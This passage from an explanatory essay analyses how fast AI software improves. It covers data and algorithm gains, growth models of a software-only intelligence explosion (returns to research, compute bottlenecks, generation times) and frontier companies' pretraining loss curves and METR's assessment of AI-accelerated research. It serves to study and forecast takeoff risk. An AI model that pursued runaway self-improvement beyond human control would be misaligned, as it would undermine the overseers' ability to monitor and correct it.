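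Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested the idea directly by training models on combinations of openly published training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and covered everything about the model and its training except the data. The earliest dataset contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest drew on the whole web and used a trained classifier to select text likely to improve a model.

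Patel and Han used ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than comparing losses, which would have been misleading because each dataset has its own level of difficulty. At 10^19 FLOP, better data reduced the computation needed for the same score by a factor of 12.0, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were nearly independent, and together they multiply to a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 per year.

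This is much slower than Epoch AI's sixfold rate, which would give a factor of 47,000 over the same period. The difference is partly because the experiment began in 2019, after the switch to the Transformer, and left out synthetic data, which AI models generate for training other models. It also covered only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Later training has also brought large gains. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, improved on some benchmarks about as much as they would have with ten times the training computation.

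The data result may not hold for large models either. Patel and Han note that a small model has little capacity and benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one can learn from almost any text and does worse if strict filtering means training it on the same text dozens of times. A study cited by Forethought found that with enough computation, it is best not to filter at all. So the gain from filtering also depends on scale, but it shrinks as models grow.

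The factor of 3.7 for models may be too low at the frontier for a different reason. Much research on model design aims to keep very large training runs from failing or running out of memory. Patel and Han point out that such work makes more computation usable, a benefit that a test with 10^19 FLOP can't detect.

### Software progress that needed more hardware

Some of the measured progress in software depended on growing hardware. Using the earlier version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, Forethought calculated that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as training compute grew. If training compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, the same innovations would have raised efficiency only 155-fold. Efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and even that slower progress would have come mostly from the Transformer.

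Distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, can have the same effect. In Epoch AI's example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capability of the model it imitated with 3% of the training computation. Researchers usually count only the small model's training, so a gain that required a large model looks like pure software progress. Synthetic data raises the same problem if a larger model generated it. Epoch AI tried to avoid this by excluding distilled models, but developers don't always disclose how they trained a model.

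Hardware also helps researchers find improvements. Josephson argued that the most valuable innovations may look useless in small experiments, so a laboratory with little hardware would overlook them. Davidson replied that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress hadn't slowed even though few laboratories could afford many runs at the largest scale. Josephson partly accepted this but noted that the experiments that leading laboratories call small are now very large by past standards.

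A 13-month doubling time is a gain of about 1.9 times a year, which matches the rate implied by Patel and Han. At that rate, the 12 orders of magnitude that Forethought once estimated for software would take 43 years instead of 15. The agreement is partly a coincidence, since one figure comes mainly from the switch to the Transformer and the other from better data. The two figures still suggest that software gains on fixed hardware could be much slower than the headline rates, which matters for models of runaway improvement.

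However, Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that AI had kept improving over the previous year although training computation grew little. It thinks better data is a more likely explanation than scale-dependent algorithms. None of these experiments covers methods from 2026, but AI companies' own loss records do.

### No known floor for AI training

No study shows that AI training is close to the theoretical minimum amount of computation, because nobody has proved what that minimum is for a given capability. Liu could compare algorithms with lower bounds because each problem had an exact definition. Theorists have no comparable definition to work from for a benchmark score.

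The closest thing to a floor in these experiments is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since the next word of a text can't always be guessed. Gundlach and colleagues estimated it at 1.9 for their dataset by fitting a curve, and other studies of similar text got values between about 1.7 and 2.0. This floor limits how good predictions can become, but not how little computation a model could need to approach it. Halving the gap between a model's loss and this floor takes about 1,700 times as much computation on the Transformer curve and about 31,000 times as much on the LSTM curve. A better design can therefore greatly reduce the computation needed, and no theorem establishes how far that reduction could go.

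Progress in leading models shows no slowdown that might indicate an unknown limit. Epoch AI found that their capability rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. That increase includes the effect of more computation, and the same test detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated cases that had none.

Even a long slowdown would be weak evidence that algorithms had reached a limit. The exponent of 3 for finding shortest paths between all pairs of points, one of the textbook problems, stood for decades before it fell in 2026.

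## Models of software-only improvement

The measured rates describe how fast software improved while people did the research and hardware kept growing. They may not hold once AI does most of the research on a fixed stock of chips. Researchers study that case with growth models, which project software progress over time from assumptions about how much harder each improvement is than the last and how much better each new system is at research.

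### Naam's quadratic model

Ramez Naam, who had argued that most real problems are too hard for AI to take off suddenly, also put the argument into numbers. He supposed that designing an intelligence of level N takes effort proportional to N², by analogy with the fastest approximate methods for simulating molecules. In his original essay, which Gwern quotes, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. He seems to have treated the AI's intelligence of 2 as a budget of 2 units of effort:

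N² = 2, so N = 1.41, which is about 70% of 2

By the same rule, a team of intelligence 1 could design only an intelligence of 1, so it could never have built the AI. Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, an updated version of the essay, gives different figures. The team built an intelligence of 2, so an intelligence of 1 must be able to supply 2² = 4 units of effort. The AI can supply twice as much:

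N² = 8, so N = 2.83, which is about 40% more than 2

Its successor gains 19%, and later gains keep shrinking. The series approaches 4, where an AI has just enough ability to design another as capable as itself. The table repeats the calculation for two other levels of difficulty.

| Difficulty of level N | First AI | Second | Third | Fourth | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | None |
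| N² | 2 | 2.83 | 3.36 | 3.67 | 4 |
| e^N | 2 | 2.69 | 2.99 | 3.10 | 3.15 |

Naam concludes that intelligence takes off only if the difficulty of creating it is linear or very close to linear. His real-world example is Intel, which used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors. Those processors helped design the next ones, but the time per doubling stayed roughly constant. The example is weaker for AI research because Intel's new chips improved its engineers' tools but not the engineers themselves.

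Gwern objects that the 70% figure can't be literally true, because an AI could copy itself and so "design" a successor 100% as intelligent with almost no effort. Gwern also objects that Naam keeps the amount of computation fixed. If each step up in intelligence takes more computation than the last, an AI that can get more computation could keep improving. Nobody who proposed an intelligence explosion required the gains to continue forever. The mathematician I. J. Good and the novelist Vernor Vinge, who made the idea well known, cared that the process would end somewhere above human intelligence.

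The copying objection refutes the 70% figure but not the revised one, in which every successor is at least as good as its designer. The objection about computation doesn't apply directly to software-only improvement, where hardware is fixed by definition. But Naam's limit also requires every design to start from nothing and take the same length of time. An AI at level 4 could design one at level 5 by working 56% longer, since the design takes 5², or 25, units of work and its usual budget is 16. If it could also build on its earlier work, quadratic difficulty would produce steady gains without limit, but still no explosion.

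Copies of an AI could also do research in parallel. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) argues that using many agents helps to solve many problems faster but helps much less with solving harder ones. This affects the value of a growing AI workforce, which his first model did not include.

### The threshold for acceleration

A more common model tracks the efficiency of software instead of intelligence. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) defines r as the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. If r is 2, doubling the effort lets the same chips run four times as many AI researchers, and if r is 0.5, about 1.4 times as many. Progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1.

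Forethought derives this threshold from three quantities:

- α is the weight of thinking, as opposed to computation for experiments, in producing research. The median estimate is 0.5.
- λ measures how well research divides among many workers. At 1, twice as many workers get twice as much done, and lower values mean that they duplicate each other's work. The median is 0.6.
- β measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. The median is 0.25.

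Since better software means more AI researchers, the growth rate of software S is proportional to S^(λα − β). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β − λα) times as long as the one before, so doublings get faster if r = λα/β is above 1. The medians give r = 1.2, slightly above that threshold.

Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled about every three months and that fully automating AI research would make doublings eight times faster. The first doubling after automation would then take about 11.4 days. The table shows how the doubling time changes after that for three values of r, with λα at its median of 0.3.

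| | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 11.4 days | 11.4 days | 11.4 days |
| Second doubling | 14.0 days | 11.4 days | 10.3 days |
| Third doubling | 17.3 days | 11.4 days | 9.3 days |
| First three together | 43 days | 34 days | 31 days |
| First ten together | 345 days | 114 days | 75 days |

After three doublings, the paths differ by less than two weeks, so a company with noisy measurements could easily fail to tell which path it was on. After ten, they differ by nine months.

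Naam's quadratic difficulty corresponds to r = 0.5 if research accumulates, because quadrupling the effort only doubles the result. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) now estimates from data on AI companies that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If the loop's strength is comparable to r, r is between 0.1 and 0.2. He still expects AI to improve very rapidly, and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

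### Where the estimate of r comes from

Forethought reaches its median of 1.2 in six steps:

1. In computer vision, the efficiency of training doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort.
2. More efficient training also allows more capable models, which are worth more than extra copies of the old ones. This doubles r to 2.8.
3. Improvements made after the main training run raise it to 4.
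4. Researchers in the past had growing amounts of computation for experiments. Without that growth, r falls to 3.
5. Some past methods worked only because hardware had reached a new scale. Correcting for this lowers r to 1.7.
6. Returns should get worse as software improves, which lowers r to 1.2 by the time AI can automate the research.

Only the first number is a direct measurement of research returns. The doubling in the second step determines whether the median falls above or below the threshold, since the same procedure gives about 0.6 without it. Forethought separately estimates r at 1 to 2 when it counts only more efficient operation of AI systems and ignores better capabilities. That estimate leaves out the two reductions for fixed hardware, which would lower it to between 0.4 and 0.8.

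Improving capability is probably worth more than adding copies, since one excellent researcher can find things that many average ones miss. It is hard to say how much more. Forethought cites small machine-learning experiments that suggest a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity that suggest 2.5. It accounts for this uncertainty by letting r range from 0.4 to 3.6, which covers both fast acceleration and a quick slowdown.

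### Forethought's forecast

Forethought's forecast begins when AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This multiplies the amount of thinking by 900, but in the growth model it makes progress only about 15 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 2.8, and thinking 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5. Surveys of researchers produced estimates of the speedup between 10 and 28. Forethought chose a median of 8 because less capable AI would already have made the easiest improvements.

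The model also needs a ceiling on software progress, which Forethought places 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the software of that time, a range it derived from human learning. Forethought assumes that r falls steadily as software approaches the ceiling, reaching zero at the ceiling. AI's effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so Forethought treats each order of magnitude as one year of progress at the recent rate.

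Drawing many random combinations of inputs from these ranges gave the following probabilities.

| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | about 60% | about 40% |
| 10 years or more | about 20% | about 10% |

Forethought attributes half of the recent rate of AI progress to hardware and half to software. Making three years of progress in one year through software alone therefore requires six years' worth of software improvements. The forecast could be too low because it assumes that hardware stops growing.

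The table shows which inputs matter. It gives the approximate years of progress in the first year, calculated from Forethought's equations by changing one input at a time and keeping the others at their medians.

| Input | Low value | Median | High value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up (2, 8, 32) | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Returns to research, r (0.4, 1.2, 3.6) | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| Orders of magnitude to the ceiling (6, 11, 16) | 3 | 4 | 5 |

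With every input at its median, r drops below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to the ceiling. Progress peaks at only about 30% above its speed just after the initial eightfold jump, so nearly all the acceleration comes from that jump. The second year brings less than a year and a half of progress. Falling returns end the burst when software is only about halfway to the ceiling, measured in orders of magnitude.

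The ceiling matters more for the 20% forecast, because ten years of progress needs at least ten orders of magnitude of room for improvement. With 2026's smaller training runs, the revised comparison with human learning leaves only 6 to 12 orders of magnitude. If every value in that range is equally likely, the chance of having enough room falls from 60% to 33%, so the 20% forecast should fall too.

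The range may still be too high. Its largest component comes from applying the scaling rule for language models to the brain. The researcher James Tillman doubts this estimate in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), because it implies that the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and would learn for a million years.

### Experiments as a bottleneck

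AI researchers learn what works by running experiments, which need chips. Once a laboratory uses its chips as well as it can, more researchers may add little. Easy discoveries also run out, so each new one may need more experiments than the last. With fixed hardware, progress would then slow no matter how many AI researchers there were.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, states the objection with a formula that economists use for output from labour and capital:

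Y = [0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of software progress, K is computation for experiments and L is the amount of thinking. All three equal 1 today. The number ρ (rho) describes how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative, each input is essential. If K stays at 1 and L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and leaves

Y = 0.5^(1/ρ)

For ρ = −0.2, an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could speed up progress by a factor of at most 0.5^(−5), or 32. The table also shows smaller increases in the amount of thinking.

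| ρ | 900 times as much thinking | A million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 1,000 | No limit |
| −0.1 | 17 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 5.7 |

Economists' estimates range from about −1.2 to −0.15. One study of US manufacturing corresponds to about −0.4, which would cap the speed-up at less than six. Davidson gives several reasons to expect less of a bottleneck in AI research:

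- The economic estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed by only about a factor of two. Applying them to a millionfold change is a huge extrapolation.
- They measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Eight AI researchers guessed that making everyone at a company as good as its best researcher would speed up progress sixfold.
- Over longer periods, businesses find new ways to use whichever input is plentiful, so ρ moves closer to 0. AI researchers could reorganise their work within days or weeks.
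- More efficient software makes experiments cheaper, so their number can grow even though the hardware doesn't.
- Laboratories need only one good route to better AI, and some routes need few large experiments.

Davidson also finds a maximum speed-up below ten implausible, because abundant researchers could choose better experiments and stop bad ones early. This argument is weaker, since sceptics doubt that judgement. Davidson estimates that ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0, a range in which bottlenecks would matter little until the amount of thinking had grown about 100,000-fold.

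The threshold for acceleration, an r of 1, suggests that bottlenecks would matter much sooner. The growth model gives thinking a constant weight of 0.5, but in the bottleneck formula that weight falls as thinking becomes more plentiful. With ρ = −0.2, it is down to 0.2 after a 900-fold increase. Since r is proportional to this weight, the median r of 1.2 would fall to 0.5. It would drop below 1 after only a fivefold increase in thinking, or a 2.3-fold increase with ρ = −0.4. This would explain Epoch AI's claim, which puzzled Davidson, that a bottleneck as strong as the one in manufacturing would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Even an r of 3.6 would fall below 1 after a 9,000-fold increase with ρ = −0.2.

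The outcome therefore depends mostly on whether better software lets researchers run more useful experiments on the same hardware. If the number of useful experiments rose in proportion to software efficiency, K would grow along with L. Neither input would then limit the other, and with Forethought's medians r would be 2.4 whatever the value of ρ. A sceptic can reply that researchers learn most from experiments close in size to the largest training runs, and that fixed hardware allows only a fixed number of those. Davidson answers that such experiments have become rarer over the past decade, because the largest runs have grown faster than the world's supply of computation, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed.

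That answer shows that progress doesn't depend only on the number of near-frontier experiments, but not that small experiments can replace them completely, since researchers also had growing amounts of computation for everything else. Naam reports that token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold, while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. This looks like a bottleneck, although AI may also have helped researchers choose better experiments, which wouldn't show up in the count.

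Davidson gives a 10 to 40% chance that software alone will raise effective training compute by at least five orders of magnitude within a year, despite the bottleneck. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* notes that experts disagree wildly about how much a million excellent AI researchers would speed up progress, and proposes experiments as the best way to find out.

### Scale-dependent algorithms in the loop

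Some methods work better at larger scale, so measured software gains partly reflect the growth of training runs. This can inflate estimates of r, which researchers often calculate by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort.

Davidson illustrates the correction with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the company calculates an efficiency gain of 3.3. If it had used the 2026 methods with only 10^25 FLOP, the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the result, so the gain on fixed hardware is 2.5.

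Davidson considers this effect small, because AI companies probably compare methods every few months, and their training runs grow little in that time. In the example, the growth rate falls by 24%. Near the threshold, that reduction still matters, because it would lower an r of 1.2 to 0.9 and turn acceleration into a slowdown.

But Forethought's median already includes such a correction. The fifth step in its estimate lowers the figure from 3 to 1.7, based on a comparison of two studies of image recognition. Efficiency doubled every 9 months in one study and every 16 months in the other, which held the level of performance fixed. That ratio is close to the 7 to 13 months that Forethought later calculated for language models, so subtracting the effect again would count it twice. If companies' own measurements are less distorted, as Davidson expects, estimates based on them need a smaller reduction.

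Josephson questions whether researchers could discover such methods at all without large experiments. Better measurement of past improvements can't settle this, because the problem would reduce the number of future ones.

### Why software can't improve infinitely fast

Without a ceiling, an r above 1 produces infinite growth by a definite date, which economists call a singularity. With r = 2, each doubling takes about 90% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into about 115 days. In a simple simulation from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), automating all software research and 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. The model goes beyond software because higher economic output also pays for more research.

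Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by Toby Ord, shows that such results depend on treating improvement as continuous. In practice it comes in steps. An AI system helps to design a successor, the company trains and deploys it, and only then can the successor begin its own work. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time. Capability reaches infinity by a finite date only if two conditions hold:

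1. The generation times shrink toward zero so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total.
2. Capability grows without limit as the generations continue.

Generations of 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on meet the first condition, since together they last 4 years. Generations of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on don't, because their total grows without limit even though each is shorter than the last. Larger improvements can't make up for this. There would be no singularity even if each AI multiplied its capability by 2 to the power of that capability.

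Generation time differs from doubling time. If every generation takes a month but each brings a larger improvement than the last, capability doubles faster and faster. Ord considers this the more likely pattern, since he thinks companies can shorten generations a lot but not to zero. Growth would speed up while generations got shorter, then settle into a fast exponential, and finally level off near some limit on capability.

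Ord's minimum training time makes almost no difference in Forethought's median case, because the speed of progress rises by only 30%. It matters in the extreme cases. With r = 3.6, the equations predict that software doubles about every 20 minutes at the fastest point, which is far too short to train a large model. One generation could contain several doublings, but the researchers would then be working with an AI that lagged behind their newest ideas. Forethought tested a version in which companies use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training, and its forecast barely changed. But that version lets training become as short as necessary, so it doesn't include Ord's minimum.

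Ord also shows that researchers can't confirm a coming singularity from a few measurements, because whether one occurs depends on what happens at all later levels of capability. He suggests that governments could require companies to report their generation times.

### Where complexity limits enter

In Naam's first model, complexity determines how steeply difficulty rises, and this rise stops progress before anything else does. But the exponent for the rise comes from simulating molecules, and no theorem gives the difficulty of designing an intelligence. The result also depends on Naam's scale for intelligence. Ord gives the example of chess ratings, where steady progress in rating points is exponential progress in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

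The same ambiguity weakens the argument that exponential difficulty would prevent an explosion. Suppose one point of intelligence means one doubling of software. With r = 2, reaching level N takes total effort proportional to 2^(N/2), so the difficulty is exponential. Progress accelerates anyway, because the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run grows as 2^N. To prove that progress must slow down, someone would have to prove that difficulty grows faster than research ability. JoshuaZ's examples of NP-hard problems don't establish this, because they show that some tasks are hard but not how much research ability each improvement adds.

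Complexity could affect Forethought's model in two ways. A lower bound could reduce the ceiling, or hard problems could make β larger and r smaller. Forethought estimated β from past research, so the estimate reflects the hardness researchers have already met but can't reflect a barrier they haven't reached.

A lower ceiling would reduce early progress only modestly. In the median case, lowering it from 16 orders of magnitude to 6 cuts the first year's gains from about 5 years' worth of progress to 3. The ceiling would have to be within about three orders of magnitude to be the main constraint that early, and no known theorem implies that it is. The difficulty of making further improvements matters much more, since the first year's gains vary from 1 year's worth of progress to 11 across the plausible range for r.

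The limit in the bottleneck formula comes from the need to learn by experiment, and the formula has no term for complexity. A faster algorithm for a textbook problem would relax that limit only if it reduced the resources experiments need or helped researchers identify which ones to skip. Ord lists intractable prediction problems as a possible cap on intelligence, but the minimum generation time depends mainly on how long it takes to build, train and test a system.

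Hard problems are therefore most likely to affect AI progress over the next several years by making each improvement take more research than the last. Companies would see from their records that each doubling of efficiency was taking more effort, even if no theorist could say which problem was responsible.

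## What AI companies' own records show

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in late 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Two weeks later, Kaplan responded with a similar curve for Anthropic. Earlier in November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had reported on an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic.

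Pachocki's purpose was to slow AI down. He wants companies to agree on limits, based partly on loss, that they won't cross until they understand and monitor their models better. The same figures can also help show whether progress is running into a physical or complexity limit.

### Loss and the entropy floor

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it assigns "chocolate" a probability of 0.5, the loss on that token is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. The pretraining loss, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity, is the average over all the tokens in a test text. A loss of 0.99 is equivalent to the uncertainty in choosing among about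 2.7 equally likely tokens, since e^0.99 is about 2.7.

The standard scaling formula predicts the loss from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. In 2022 DeepMind researchers estimated E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28 for general text. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the second term is 0.083 and the third is 0.163. The loss is therefore 1.94, of which E makes up 87%.

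E is the entropy floor, the loss of a perfect predictor. If a text reports the toss of a fair coin, no predictor can average a loss below ln 2 on the result. Faster chips and better algorithms don't help, because the preceding text doesn't reveal the result. The entropy floor is therefore a statistical limit, separate from the physical and complexity limits.

The statistical and complexity limits can be hard to separate in measurements. Researchers estimate E by fitting a curve to the losses of real models, so their estimate may include text that is predictable in principle but not with any feasible amount of computation. Suppose a file contains an encrypted page followed by the page itself. A machine with unlimited time could try every 128-bit key and then predict the page almost perfectly, but a real model can't. On a loss curve, the resulting error would look the same as error caused by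 randomness. Ordinary text probably contains little material like this.

### OpenAI's thirteen models

OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the latest models are below 0.8. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 scored almost the same as GPT-4, a model nearly three years older. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

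In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the series. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. The fit excludes OpenAI's newest internal model.

This is surprising because, under the scaling formula, each tenfold increase in computation removes the same proportion of the loss above the floor, so the absolute gains should get smaller. If a company's effective compute grew at a constant rate, its loss curve would flatten.

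The faster rate can't last long, either. At 0.156 a year, a loss of 0.8 would reach zero in about five years, and it has to level off before then because code isn't perfectly predictable. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.5, the loss would reach it in less than two years at that rate. Nobody outside OpenAI can say where the floor is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists this uncertainty among four problems that Pachocki himself raised.

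The floor also determines how much software or hardware progress the fall represents. The table shows how much more effective compute a fall from 0.90 to 0.80 would take. DeepMind's estimates imply that the loss above the floor is proportional to C^(−0.154), where C is computation, when developers balance model size and data well. Gundlach and colleagues' Transformer curve has an exponent of −0.093. Both exponents were estimated on other kinds of text, so the figures are only a guide.

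| Assumed floor | Increase needed, exponent 0.154 | Increase needed, exponent 0.093 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 times | 3.6 times |
| 0.3 | 3.3 times | 7 times |
| 0.5 | 6.5 times | 22 times |
| 0.7 | 90 times | 1,700 times |

The same fall could mean a modest or an enormous improvement. In the discussion of backslashN's post, Vladimir_Nesov considered the possibility that new pretraining methods in 2026 were worth about a threefold increase in effective compute. A gain of that size would fit a low floor.

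### Faster research or delayed work

The simplest explanation for the break is that OpenAI started using much more computation. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would show how much of the fall came from the extra computation. Better algorithms or better data could also have caused the fall. If OpenAI trained its newer models on more code, they would do better on a test made of code even if they hadn't improved much at anything else.

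The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes partly from how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. It also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change. Longer tokens contain more information and are harder to guess, so if the new tokenizer cut code into longer pieces, progress in 2024 was better than it looks. The tokenizer change can't explain a break in 2026, but it could make the change of pace look larger than it was.

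Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence against the worry about code. Ivanov measured the loss of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended. The choice of text made little difference to the results. But Ivanov did not test OpenAI's models, and OpenAI may have changed its mix of data more sharply.

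On LessWrong, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) explains the break without any acceleration in research. In gw's account, OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problems, applied two years of ordinary human research together, and used the hardware it had accumulated in the meantime. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and the break occurs at almost exactly that time. gw isn't certain that this account is true but considers it the default explanation that others have to beat.

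If gw is right, the long-run average is a better guide to the future than the rate since February. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the latest models in November 2026, loss fell by a little over 0.11, or about 0.03 a year. That is a fifth of the recent rate and not much above the old one. It should be possible to tell the two explanations apart during 2027, because progress would slow once a backlog ran out but not if research had become faster. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Pachocki expects progress to speed up, and thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

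There may be fewer than 13 independent data points. Vladimir_Nesov thinks both companies probably continue training existing base models instead of always starting from scratch. Several points on a curve could then come from one long training run, and a single good design would lower all of them.

### Anthropic's curve and its training budgets

*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic's record starts with Claude 1 in 2023 and ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, on overall capability. OpenAI's backlog can't explain the drop in Anthropic's loss. But one unreleased model is weak evidence of a trend, and Anthropic may simply have given it more computation.

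Readers can compare the two companies' slopes but not their losses, because each company tests its models on its own code, and one company's code may be easier to predict than the other's.

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. His evidence includes the size of Anthropic's training runs. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, says many of the 2026 Claude models took far less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Outsiders had generally guessed too high, so anyone who inferred software efficiency from their guesses would have credited hardware with gains that came from software.

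Yet Kaplan also calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because a company uses most of its chips for other things. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours at 40% utilization. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million, or 1.4% of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026. The rest pays for experiments, other training runs and serving customers.

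The algorithms behind a small final training run came out of experiments on a growing stock of hardware, so the run is not an example of software-only improvement. To find out what would happen if the hardware stopped growing, researchers would need to know the number and size of the experiments behind each improvement, which neither loss curve shows. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that companies report how they allocate their computation, which would provide some of this information.

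### Gains that loss leaves out

Models go through a second stage of training called reinforcement learning, in which they practise tasks such as writing code and the developer rewards successful attempts. Pretraining loss doesn't measure what they learn in this stage. Kaplan shows how much this matters by comparing loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The figures below come from two news reports on Kaplan's post. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) gives the capability scores of OpenAI's models, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the losses and the Claude scores.

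| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | similar for all three Sonnets, on Anthropic's own test | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

GPT-4.5 predicts code better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. OpenAI's flat loss curve from 2023 to 2025 therefore doesn't reflect the rapid progress in that period. Developers had found another way to improve AI, but anyone watching only pretraining loss might have concluded that it was approaching a limit.

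Ivanov tried to measure how much progress happens outside pretraining. Ivanov predicted the Epoch Capabilities Index scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from their pretraining loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that progress would have continued without any improvement in loss (35 to 75%, allowing for statistical error).

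So even if loss reached the entropy floor, a model could keep getting better at using what it had learned. Predicting the next word of a proof as well as possible is also a different task from finding the proof. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading companies, especially if reinforcement learning were the only method left.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers the whole research process. METR's staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

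Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate of the speedup as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training computation isn't the cause.

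Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's are still unsure how to combine it.

The published scores have other possible explanations. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways. A one-time jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, fits the data quite well. dprkay thinks progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and has only recently doubled. Hiring may also have contributed. Two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mention it, and one considers it the biggest factor.

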